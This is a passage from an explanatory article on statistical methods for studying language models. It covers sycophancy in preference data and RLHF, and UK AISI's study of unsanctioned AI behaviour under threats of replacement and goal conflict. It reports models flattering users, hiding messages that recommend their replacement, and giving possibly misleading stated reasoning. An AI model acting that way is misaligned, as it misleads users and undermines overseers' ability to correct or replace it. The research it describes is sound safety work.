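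To check how sensitive the results were to the data and features used, the researchers refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also refitted it with previously included features removed. Matching the user's beliefs remained among the most predictive features throughout, although being authoritative was more predictive in some versions.

### What "all else equal" holds fixed

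Sharma and colleagues conclude that, all else equal, the data somewhat favour responses that match the user's beliefs. In the regression, "all else equal" means that GPT-4 judged the two responses to be tied on every other listed feature. It doesn't cover unlisted features, such as length. *WorldPM* (2025), which examines preference models at different scales, reports that human choices correlate more strongly with a response's length than with its formatting. If responses that match the user's beliefs also tend to be longer, the regression will attribute some of the effect of length to belief-matching.

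Hiding a listed feature shows how much the results would change if the researchers had left it out, but it can't show the effect of adding a feature unlike any on the list.

The labels can also be wrong. Sharma and colleagues checked some by hand and found similar results with Claude 2 as the labeller. They argue that the remaining errors are unlikely to matter much because the dataset is large. But a large dataset only reduces random variation in the estimates and doesn't remove any bias from labelling errors.

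Suppose raters care only about truth. Users are usually right, so agreement and truth have a correlation of 0.5, with both standardised. GPT-4 labels agreement perfectly, but its label for truth includes random noise with a variance of 0.25. (The label is still good, with a correlation of 0.89 with the truth.) If b₁ is the coefficient on the truth label and b₂ the coefficient on agreement, a linear regression of the raters' preference gives

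1.25b₁ + 0.5b₂ = 1

0.5b₁ + b₂ = 0.5

so b₁ = 0.75 and b₂ = 0.125. Agreement gets a positive coefficient although the raters ignore it, because it carries information about truth that the noisy label has lost.

Errors that are correlated across features can distort the results more. If GPT-4 tends to describe whichever response it favours as truer, better written and closer to the user's views, then all three labels partly measure overall quality. The regression will split the effect of quality among them in a way that needn't match the raters' reasons.

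Recent work on machine labelling supports this concern. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a true effect of 1.0 was estimated at about 0.62 when the labeller made random errors. Two labellers that were more accurate but made systematic errors produced larger biases in the opposite direction. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labelling errors can bias a regression even if more than 90% of the labels are correct. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), language models' errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship.

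Statisticians have partial remedies. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes methods that use a smaller human-labelled sample to correct a regression on many machine labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* describes a method that instead combines labels from at least three imperfect labellers.

These methods can't repair a poor definition. In simulations for *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), an incomplete definition of the label left a bias that one such correction couldn't remove, even as the model's labelling errors approached zero. The definition is also a problem for the sycophancy regression. GPT-4 had to decide which response agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Both a vegetarian recipe for a user who asked for one and an endorsement of a user's conspiracy theory would count as a match.

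### Whether the user was right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), which Meta published in October, starts from the observation that a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. A language model judged whether each claim by the user was valid, then placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response shows inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

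The researchers graded 41,783 instances from three datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowd-workers, and Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Gap in points | Agrees more, if the two differ |
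|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The 59% figure for HH-RLHF is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues' largest effects imply. However, the two figures estimate different quantities, because the later study doesn't hold other features fixed, so the more agreeable response may also have been longer or warmer.

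The gap depends on whether the user was right, but not in the same way everywhere:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

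The results for valid claims support the explanation that raters choose agreement because it is correct. That explanation doesn't fit the Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims, where the gap is largest. However, estimates from small subsets are noisy. With 100 pairs, about the smallest number reported, the standard error would be around 7 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared how often preferred and rejected responses showed inappropriate agreement. The gaps were only +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Chatbot Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement.

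The gaps are small largely because the two responses in most pairs don't differ in whether they show inappropriate agreement. In HH-RLHF, both responses or neither showed it in 84.8% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, raters chose the inappropriately agreeable response 58% of the time, almost the same as the 59% for agreement in general. They chose the inappropriately agreeable response 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. So in two of the three datasets, raters slightly favor agreement that the grader considers unwarranted. Few pairs show this preference, but a reward model could learn it from them.

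The grader agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test responses, and every error was a false positive for inappropriate agreement. Errors at that rate would shrink a gap of 2.7 points to 2.3. Errors may be more frequent on the preference data, where three different graders agreed on which response was more validating in only 54% to 61% of pairs. All three still found that preferred responses were more agreeable in every dataset.

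### The reward model learns the preference

To test the reward model behind Claude 2 directly, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. They used the model to score a persuasive response that agreed with the user and a truthful one that didn't. The agreeable response scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. But the brief corrections gave no explanation, so the scores may have reflected detail. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the agreeable response still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

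The 45% is hard to interpret because the researchers defined difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. If the reward model had similar gaps in knowledge, it could have chosen the false response because it failed to detect the error. The agreeable responses were also unusually persuasive, since the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 samples.

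Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred the explained corrections too, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging someone else's conversation, so wanting their own opinions confirmed can't fully explain their mistakes. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may be difficulty spotting well-written falsehoods.

A reward model can also exaggerate the preferences in its data. *WorldPM* found that preference models' predictions correlated more strongly with style than the human choices did, though the difference shrank as the models and datasets grew. An accurate measurement of how much raters favor a feature can therefore underestimate how much a reward model relies on that feature.

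*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) proposes a more direct test than correlation. It creates designed data by rewriting a response to change one feature, such as the amount of jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly the same. It then measures how often the preference model scores the rewritten version higher and how often the model's choice differs from that of most human judges. The human comparison distinguishes biases the model learned from people's preferences from biases it added.

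Another option is to build a reward model whose use of features is visible. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, had a language model score each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability. They standardised the scores and fitted a logistic regression to the differences between paired responses. The reward for a response y is then

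r(y) = Σ λᵢrᵢ(y)

where rᵢ(y) is its score on feature i and λᵢ is the fitted coefficient. Sharma and colleagues used a similar regression to describe raters, but here the regression is the reward model, so its coefficients show exactly how the reward depends on each score.

The scores are less transparent. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, helpfulness had the largest coefficient (0.246). With Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model, failure to consider the context had the largest (0.420). The human choices came from the same dataset, so the change in coefficients reflects how the two models scored the responses. The list has no feature for agreeing with the user's beliefs, but sycophancy could still enter if the scorer rates agreement as helpful.

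Go and colleagues report that two such models trained on separate halves of the data diverged less than two ordinary reward models did. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from HH-RLHF. Claude 2, standing in for human judges, preferred the chosen response to a random one 81% of the time with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, 74% with Flan-T5-XL and 59% with an ordinary reward model. They didn't test whether such models reduce sycophancy.

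### Training amplifies it

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the next step mathematically. In the standard theory, RLHF raises the reward while keeping the chatbot close to its starting point. The trained chatbot then gives a response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(βr(y))

where π₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its reward, and β measures how strongly training pursues reward. Let s be 1 for a response that endorses the user's false claim and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of such responses before training. For a small β, training changes this share by about

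β × Cov(s, r) = β × p(1 − p) × (average reward when s = 1 − average reward when s = 0)

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result in the same terms, stating that the covariance between endorsement and reward across the starting model's own responses determines the direction of the change.

This covariance doesn't hold other features fixed, so a positive coefficient on agreement "all else equal" doesn't imply that training will increase sycophancy. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for agreement and subtracts 0.3 for any falsehood it detects. Endorsing a false claim lowers the reward by 0.1 if the reward model detects the error, so training makes such endorsements rarer. If the reward model misses the error, endorsing the claim raises the reward by 0.2 and becomes more common.

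The analysis assumes unlimited data for the reward model and exact optimisation. In practice, Sharma and colleagues got mixed results. They sampled up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, the chosen responses were swayed less often by users' suggested answers and repeated fewer of users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback became more biased towards work that users said they liked. In a different model, feedback and answers became more biased, but repetition of mistakes showed no clear trend.

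They also changed the reward directly by adding a request for truthful responses, and the assistant's agreement to it, to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Selecting responses with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than selecting with the original. The chatbot was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward. The original reward model therefore left some avoidable sycophancy in place, even where selecting with it reduced sycophancy overall.

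Bhattacharjee and colleagues intervened on the reward used to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, another language model scored them using a written rubric, and training made the above-average responses more likely. For each of 20 values, such as empathy or social harmony, one rubric emphasised the value and a paired rubric emphasised its opposite. None of the rubrics emphasising a value mentioned sycophancy, but the one for social harmony included an instruction to favour responses that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

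After 1,000 training steps, the models showed inappropriate agreement in 39.88% of tests with the emphasised rubrics and 36.93% with their opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. With a neutral rubric, the rate was 37.89%. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values and grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500.

This is good causal evidence that training can turn a bias in the reward into behaviour. The size of the effect is less informative, because the researchers had selected values that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also isn't evidence that human raters favour sycophancy, since one language model wrote the rubrics and another applied them.

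### The deployed chatbot flatters its users

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the chatbots they tested in 2023. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer. All five had been trained on human feedback, so there was no chatbot without that training to compare them with. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which the researchers take as a sign that earlier stages of training contributed.

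Information about the user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each containing a questionable claim, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person. Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

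A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect doesn't come simply from adding a profile. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Each model answered the same message in both conditions, so the profile caused the increase in these tests. Real profiles are usually less tidy than invented ones, and the researchers caution that the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

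The profile experiment shows that the amount of flattery depends on more than the model's training. This is compatible with the explanation from human feedback, because training could have made the models respond to profiles in this way. The 6.97 points are a change in a chatbot's behaviour, while the 2.3-point gap in HH-RLHF is a difference between responses in a dataset, so we can't conclude from them that profiles matter three times as much as raters.

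The Meta study weakens the claim that raters generally prefer responses that agree with users, whether or not the users are right. The preference nearly disappears in Community Alignment, and much of it in the other datasets is for agreement with claims that deserved it. The study is still consistent with a narrower claim, that some preference datasets slightly favour unwarranted agreement and that a reward model could learn this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves note that a dataset full of valid claims might teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

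Neither study tests the whole chain, because neither changes the human preference data and then trains a chatbot on the result. A developer could run this test by reweighting HH-RLHF until inappropriate agreement no longer predicted the raters' choices. She would train one reward model and chatbot on the original data and another pair on the reweighted data, with everything else the same, then compare how often the two chatbots endorse false claims. She would need several training runs on each dataset, since chance differences between runs could otherwise hide an effect of a few percentage points.

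## Regression on randomised prompts and environments

A developer can study how a prompt affects a finished chatbot by changing many features of the prompt at random, collecting thousands of responses and fitting a regression to them. This only requires running the chatbot again, whereas studying how preference data shapes a chatbot requires training several.

Suppose an AI assistant sorts its user's messages, and she wants to know what makes it hide some of them. Her scenario has two optional sentences. One threatens to replace the assistant (A), and the other tells it that somebody will review its actions (B). Before each run, she flips one coin for A and another for B. As in the padding experiment, randomisation removes the confounding. The coins are independent, so leaving B out of the regression causes no omitted-variable bias apart from chance correlations, which shrink as she adds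 runs. The coefficient on A in a linear regression therefore estimates

effect of A = average, over the settings of B, of (rate with A − rate without A)

This is an average causal effect because she sets A herself. The average weights each setting of B by how often her coin produces it. Every run provides evidence about every factor, so testing 12 factors together takes far fewer runs than 12 separate experiments of the same precision.

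### Twelve factors in eleven environments

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this design to study unsanctioned behaviour, their term for a model acting on its own in ways that violate norms or people's intentions. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

The 11 test environments were built from six basic scenarios. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an AI security analyst can fail to report an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's systems. In a third, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it.

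The researchers varied 12 factors and called six of them strategic because the instrumental convergence thesis suggests these six should matter. According to this thesis, agents with almost any goal have reason to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying in operation.

| Factor | Group | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the model's standing instructions give it a goal |
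| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether people at the company have aims that conflict with that goal |
| Threat | Strategic | Whether the company plans to replace the model, plans something milder or aimed at another AI, or neither |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether somebody will review the model's actions |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Whether people can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
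| Anti-misalignment instruction | Non-strategic | Whether the instructions discourage actions that people wouldn't want |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | Whether the model should act alone or consult people |
| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | How the model should think about its task |
| Filler | Non-strategic | How much irrelevant material the scenario contains |
| Date | Non-strategic | When the scenario takes place |
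| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | The label that the model should put around its reasoning |

They drew the factors' values independently for each run and collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models. GPT-5 judged whether each sample contained the behaviour in question. The values combine in about 7.4 million ways, so most combinations never occurred. The regression covers them by assuming that each factor adds its own fixed amount to the log odds:

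log odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here Fᵢ is the value of factor i, and cᵢ assigns a number to each possible value. The intercept b differs for each pair of model and environment, because some models misbehave much more than others. The regression is Bayesian, with a prior centred on zero for every effect, and gives each estimate a 95% interval.

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because a difference in percentage points can hide how large a change is. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but the odds grow about fivefold in the first case and by only 17% in the second. Changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds.

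Expressing effects as odds ratios makes it possible to average them over environments with very different starting rates, but odds ratios are easy to misread. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold rise in the rate. That is accurate for rare behaviour, but from a starting rate of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise the rate only to 60%.

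### The balance between the two groups

To compare strategic and non-strategic factors, the researchers fitted four regressions for each model and recorded the log-likelihood of each, which is higher when a regression predicts the outcomes better. Let L₀ be the log-likelihood with no factors, L_S with the strategic ones, L_N with the non-strategic ones, and L_SN with all 12. The strategic share is

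½ [(L_S − L₀) + (L_SN − L_N)] / (L_SN − L₀)

This is the Shapley value of the strategic factors when each group counts as a single feature, divided by the total for all 12 factors.

Across the 17 models with enough data, the strategic factors contributed slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. That range is the spread between models, not a margin of error. The paper shows the 95% intervals only as error bars in its charts.

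UK AISI acknowledges that the share is hard to interpret, because a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The share also depends on how often each value of a factor occurred. The researchers included a goal instruction in 89% of runs, so that factor varied little. If they had included it in half the runs, the same effect on the odds would have explained roughly two and a half times as much of the variation.

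UK AISI's summary also attributes roughly half of "all changes in behaviour" to strategic factors, but the formula divides only the variation that the regression explains. The researchers reran a few selected pairs of model and environment 30 times per configuration to estimate how much variation any function of the settings could explain. A larger regression that also included scenario-specific details captured about half of this explainable variation on average. The 12 factors alone often captured much less.

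Some of the omitted details, such as how theatrical a security alert sounded, had large effects. Omitting them shrinks the odds ratios, as in the example of politeness and risky requests, so a factor's effect within one fixed version of a scenario may be larger than the reported average.

### Capability and goal conflict

The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, from models such as GPT-4o up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They found no clear trend across these groups in the balance between strategic and non-strategic factors.

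Goal instructions and goal conflict had the largest and most consistent effects among the strategic factors. Their odds ratios were roughly 1.5, and in separate regressions for each pair of model and environment, 92% of their clear effects were in the expected direction. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence also had large effects.

The more capable groups of models were more sensitive to goal conflict, although individual models varied a lot. The effect was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in the chip-purchase scenario. They almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but often asked the user to confirm first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a stronger disagreement may be a good reason to check with the user, so the trend is weaker evidence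 of dangerous goals than it may seem.

Excluding this environment and three others with ambiguous behaviour greatly reduced the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict in the two more capable groups.

The data for individual models can also be narrow. GPT-5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in only one of the 11 environments, where it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 30% of runs. The researchers attribute some of these cases to confusion. Even with a large total sample, researchers can't tell how a factor affects GPT-5 in environments where it never misbehaved.

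### Circular analysis

The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments. They had to modify the environments until it appeared, sometimes rewriting large parts or trying around a dozen changes. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which researchers select a scenario because it produces an effect and then treat the effect as a discovery.

Suppose accidents of wording determine whether a scenario elicits misbehaviour. With a threat present, each wording has a 10% chance of producing misbehaviour in 30% of runs and a 90% chance of producing none. Without the threat, each wording has the same chances, independent of its result with the threat, so threats make no difference on average.

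Researchers who keep rewriting the threatening version until misbehaviour appears will end up with a rate of 30%. If they then delete the threat, the expected rate is 10% × 30% = 3%, so the threat seems to have raised misbehaviour tenfold. Randomising the threat at this stage would confirm the difference, because it is real for the wording they selected, but it would be a mistake to conclude that threats have this effect in general.

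As precautions, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly drawn combinations of factors, rather than on one combination they expected to cause trouble, and chose the models for these tests at random. If half the test runs in the example had included the threat, the researchers would have been as likely to keep a wording that worked only without the threat as one that worked only with it.

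The draws were uneven, however. The researchers included a goal conflict in 75% of runs to see more unsanctioned behaviour. A modification that worked only with a conflict would therefore have raised the overall rate three times as much as one that worked only without a conflict, so they were more likely to keep the first kind. They acknowledge that this could bias the results towards less misbehaviour in the rarer conditions, but don't consider it a major limitation. Drawing both values equally often while adjusting the environments would have avoided the problem.

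Even without any such bias, the results come from scenarios that the researchers adjusted to produce misbehaviour. They say it is unclear how well the findings apply to more natural settings.

### Every version of one prompt

When a prompt has few enough components, researchers can run every combination instead of a random sample. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) did this for the question "3+2=" in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*. Before the question, they placed one of seven instructions or none, and any subset of ten worked sums, five labelled correct and five labelled incorrect. This gives 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

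The researchers ran all the prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt's score was the probability that the model's next token was "5", divided by that probability when the prompt contained only the question. A linear regression with one coefficient per prompt component explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B (76% in the body of the paper).

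Every incorrect sum in the second set lowered the average score of both models. The effects of instructions were much less predictable:

| Instruction | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend you're a math expert. | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| Ignore what I say next. | +0.069 | −2.929 |
| To do addition, add the two numbers. | +0.176 | +0.130 |
| To do addition, subtract the two numbers. | +0.134 | +0.069 |
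| To do subtraction, subtract the two numbers. | −0.037 | −0.774 |
| To do subtraction, add the two numbers. | +0.053 | −0.144 |

Asking GPT-OSS-20B to act as a maths expert lowered its score slightly more than telling it to ignore what came next. A false rule for addition helped both models, though less than the true rule did. Perhaps mentioning addition helps whether or not the rule is right, but the regression can't test this. The score depends only on the next token, so an instruction that leads a model to begin its answer with words would lower the score even if the answer were correct.

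The researchers ran every combination of components, so confounding between components can't explain these results. Random noise can't explain them either, because the researchers computed each probability directly instead of sampling answers. The regression's errors come from interactions between components, and they can be large. For the question alone, the regression predicts a score of 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B, when the true score is 1 by definition. This means it predicts a 73% chance of "5" where the model gives 22%. This error hardly affects the R-squared, because the question alone is only one of 8,192 prompts.

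### What averages hide

In the message-sorting scenario, let B now be a sentence that gives the assistant a goal. Suppose the assistant hides messages 40% of the time when A and B are both present, and never otherwise. Each sentence is present in half the runs.

| A | B | Actual rate | Prediction of a linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0% | −10% |
| Present | Absent | 0% | 10% |
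| Absent | Present | 0% | 10% |
| Present | Present | 40% | 30% |

When A is present, B is also present half the time, so the average rate is 20%. When A is absent, the rate is zero. The regression therefore estimates an effect of 20 percentage points for A, and the same for B. Both are correct averages, but neither sentence has any effect on its own. The regression still explains two-thirds of the variation between the four rates, not far below the 72% for Mistral-7B.

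As with datamodel coefficients, A's average effect depends on how often B is present. It would be 4 points if B appeared in 10% of runs and 36 points if B appeared in 90%. A developer could ignore A if their product never includes B, but would need to know that adding A raises the rate by 40 points if it always does.

Changing one factor at a time can be worse than regression on randomised prompts. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests groups of AI agents this way, altering one part of the set-up and holding everything else at a fixed starting point. If sentences A and B affected the output only when both were present, and the starting point had neither, then neither sentence would appear to matter.

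A logistic regression handles the example better because it multiplies odds instead of adding percentages, but its coefficients can still mislead. Suppose the rate is 1% in the first three rows and 40% in the last. The fitted regression predicts 39% when both sentences are present, close to the actual 40%. But it gives each sentence an odds ratio of about 32, and neither sentence has any effect without the other.

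The remedy is to add an interaction term, a column that equals 1 only when A and B are both present. Lauziere and colleagues added such terms for combinations of up to four worked sums. Most of the terms they selected for pairs of false sums were positive, so a second false sum usually did less additional damage than the first. With these interactions, the best regressions explained about 86% of the variation for Mistral-7B but only 80% for GPT-OSS-20B. No interaction term combined an instruction with a worked sum, so such combinations may account for some of the remaining variation.

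Järviniemi and colleagues barely tested interactions. They checked whether efficacy mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or under particular reasoning instructions, and found no significant interactions. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and harder to measure. That may be true on average, but the instrumental convergence thesis predicts some interactions. For example, a conflict with the model's goal should matter more if the model has been given a goal.

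Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. Adding irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on it in Google's.

### Compound treatments

Randomising whether a prompt includes a passage can establish that adding the passage changed the output, but not which property of the passage caused the change. A sentence threatening an assistant with replacement also makes the prompt longer, changes its tone and may make the scene look like a test. These properties are perfectly collinear because they are always added or left out together.

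In the AISI study, the prompts usually conveyed the goal conflict through several paragraphs of messages about a change in company strategy, while the information about efficacy was often subtler. In one version, the user's calendar showed a meeting with an email's intended recipient, so withholding the email wouldn't keep the information from that person. A larger odds ratio for goal conflict than for efficacy may mean that models are more sensitive to conflict, or only that the scenario gave it more space.

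The factors also affected how often models said they might be in a test. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed at least some suspicion in 30% of the transcripts the researchers checked. Across the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats changed the odds of such remarks by a factor of up to about two. A threat could therefore change a model's behaviour partly by making it suspect a test.

In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised that it was being tested and refused to take part. The judge counted the refusal as unsanctioned because the model hadn't reported the security incident. In this case, suspicion raised the measured rate of misbehaviour, although the model had explicitly rejected covering anything up.

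Adding suspicion to the regression would not fully solve the problem, because the researchers randomised the threat but not suspicion, which arises during the run and may share causes with the behaviour. They considered such a regression and found no strong evidence either way in their data.

A better approach is to vary the bundled properties separately:

- **Length.** *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), which studies how language affects the results of agent tests, includes 1,080 runs in an environment padded with extra text. A comparison like this can help to separate the effect of a passage's content from the effect of its length.
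- **Resemblance to a test.** *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives models classic psychology experiments. Half the prompts name the experiment and the other half present the same task as routine work.
- **Wording and format.** *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* presents the same information in different forms, such as a table or a narrative. If a threat changes behaviour no more than a new format does, its meaning may not be responsible.

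Some properties are hard to separate. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* also tells some models that they value "group harmony highly", then measures outcomes such as conformity. It acknowledges that the description's wording overlaps with several of the outcomes, so a model could be following something close to an instruction rather than expressing a personality.

The AISI study has a partial control of this kind for threats. Some runs contain a threat to a different AI or a milder threat, such as a restriction on the model's abilities. These can be compared with threats of replacement, which share some of the alarming content but differ in what is at stake for the model.

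### From a threat to a motive

If careful controls confirm that a threat of replacement makes a model hide more messages, the model may be seeking to preserve itself, but the result also has other explanations.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe a possible explanation in which the model has no special tendency towards self-preservation. Researchers who search hard enough for a prompt may be able to manipulate a model into almost any behaviour, and resisting shutdown may just be the behaviour they searched for. Varying the threat helps to test this explanation but doesn't show why the threat matters. UK AISI raises a similar question about goal conflict. A model might delete a message to advance its own goals, or the conflict might make it more likely to notice that it can delete the message. A model could also be playing the part of a threatened AI in a story.

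These explanations predict different behaviour in new situations. A model that wants to survive should respond to a quiet, technical threat as well as a dramatic one, and should stop hiding messages when hiding them can't prevent its replacement. The efficacy factor comes closest to testing the second prediction. Its effects were small, which the researchers regard as some evidence that models aren't strongly driven by consequences. They add that the cues may have been too subtle and that they don't know what effects the models believed their actions would have.

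A more direct test would check whether efficacy matters more when the model is under threat. The researchers do not report testing this interaction. A positive result would make self-preservation more plausible, although a model imitating stories about threatened AIs might behave the same way.

A model's stated reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. In one run, Claude Opus 4 hid a message that criticised the assistant and wrote that the message would reach the user anyway, although its instructions said the user would not see hidden messages unless he searched for them. The researchers can't tell whether the model was confused, gave a reason that wasn't its real one, or was trying to mislead anyone who read its reasoning.

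UK AISI concludes in its summary that the results support the claim that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflect "genuine misalignment". The paper more cautiously states that the study provides no direct evidence about instrumental convergence or scheming, because the researchers did not explicitly model what the AI systems believed or were trying to achieve. The paper's position is better supported, because the regression shows only that stronger incentives raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour on average, and a response to incentives can come from following instructions, playing a role or pursuing a goal.

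*Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, a personal post by a member of the team, argues that almost all existing research on propensities supports the claim that models trained with the best current methods still sometimes take seriously misaligned actions. According to the post, this research does not distinguish that claim from the further claim that models take these actions for the reasons given in theoretical arguments, such as instrumental convergence.

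It proposes that researchers write down explicit hypotheses about how models make decisions and judge them by how well they predict behaviour in environments not used to form them. For the message-sorting assistant, one hypothesis might be that it acts to prevent its own replacement, and another that it responds to dramatic cues. Researchers could compare the two by writing new scenarios that describe a serious threat in dull language and a harmless change in alarming language.

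## From input effects to internal mechanism

A developer can compare the two hypotheses about the message-sorting assistant by writing new scenarios, because they predict different behaviour. Other hypotheses about a model's internals predict the same output for every prompt, and then new prompts can't help. The underdetermination argument uses this possibility to show that attribution scores can't identify a mechanism:

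1. Different internal computations can produce the same output on every possible input.
2. An attribution method calculates its scores from how the output depends on the input, usually for only a small sample of inputs.
3. Two models with the same outputs therefore get the same scores, even if they work differently inside.
4. So the scores can't single out the computation that a model performs.

Arithmetic proves the first premise, since a network can add three numbers as (x + y) + z or as x + (y + z) and always get the same total. The second premise holds for LIME, SHAP, ContextCite and regressions on prompts. It also holds for gradients and Integrated Gradients, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients with respect to their inputs. Attention weights and GradCAM are exceptions, since they depend on what happens in particular layers.

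In practice, scores leave even more open than the argument requires. AND and OR had the same Shapley values although their outputs differ.

Scores can still rule out some computations. If changing z changes the total, the network doesn't ignore z. The mechanism matters even when two models give the same outputs on every input tested, because developers check only a small sample and the models may disagree elsewhere. Developers also edit and retrain their models, and the right repair depends on the mechanism, as with the moderation model that counts tokens and the one that adds a little for every word.

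### Swapping an intermediate value

To tell the two ways of adding apart, we can run each network on the inputs [4, 5, 6] and record its intermediate sum. We then run it on [1, 3, 5], but replace the intermediate sum with the recorded one.

| | (x + y) + z | x + (y + z) |
|---|---|---|
| Output on [1, 3, 5] | 9 | 9 |
| Shapley values, with a baseline of zero | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Intermediate sum on [1, 3, 5] | 4 | 8 |
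| Intermediate sum on [4, 5, 6] | 9 | 11 |
| Output on [1, 3, 5] after the swap | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

This swap is called an interchange intervention or activation patching. An activation is a number that a network computes before producing its output.

The first column follows an example in a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab. In a real network, nobody labels the intermediate sum, so the researcher has to guess where it is. The network in the post has three hidden neurons. Suppose the researcher thinks the third one holds x + y. She copies its value from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] and checks whether the output is 14. She doesn't need to know how the neuron encodes the sum, because the rest of the network processes the copied value as it would any other.

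One swap isn't enough, because both ways of adding can give the same output after it. If the other run had used [4, 5, 8], for example, both would have given 14. The researcher repeats the test on many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesised algorithm's output after the same swap. If every variable in the algorithm has a counterpart in the network and the outputs match after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A network can fail this test even if it gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

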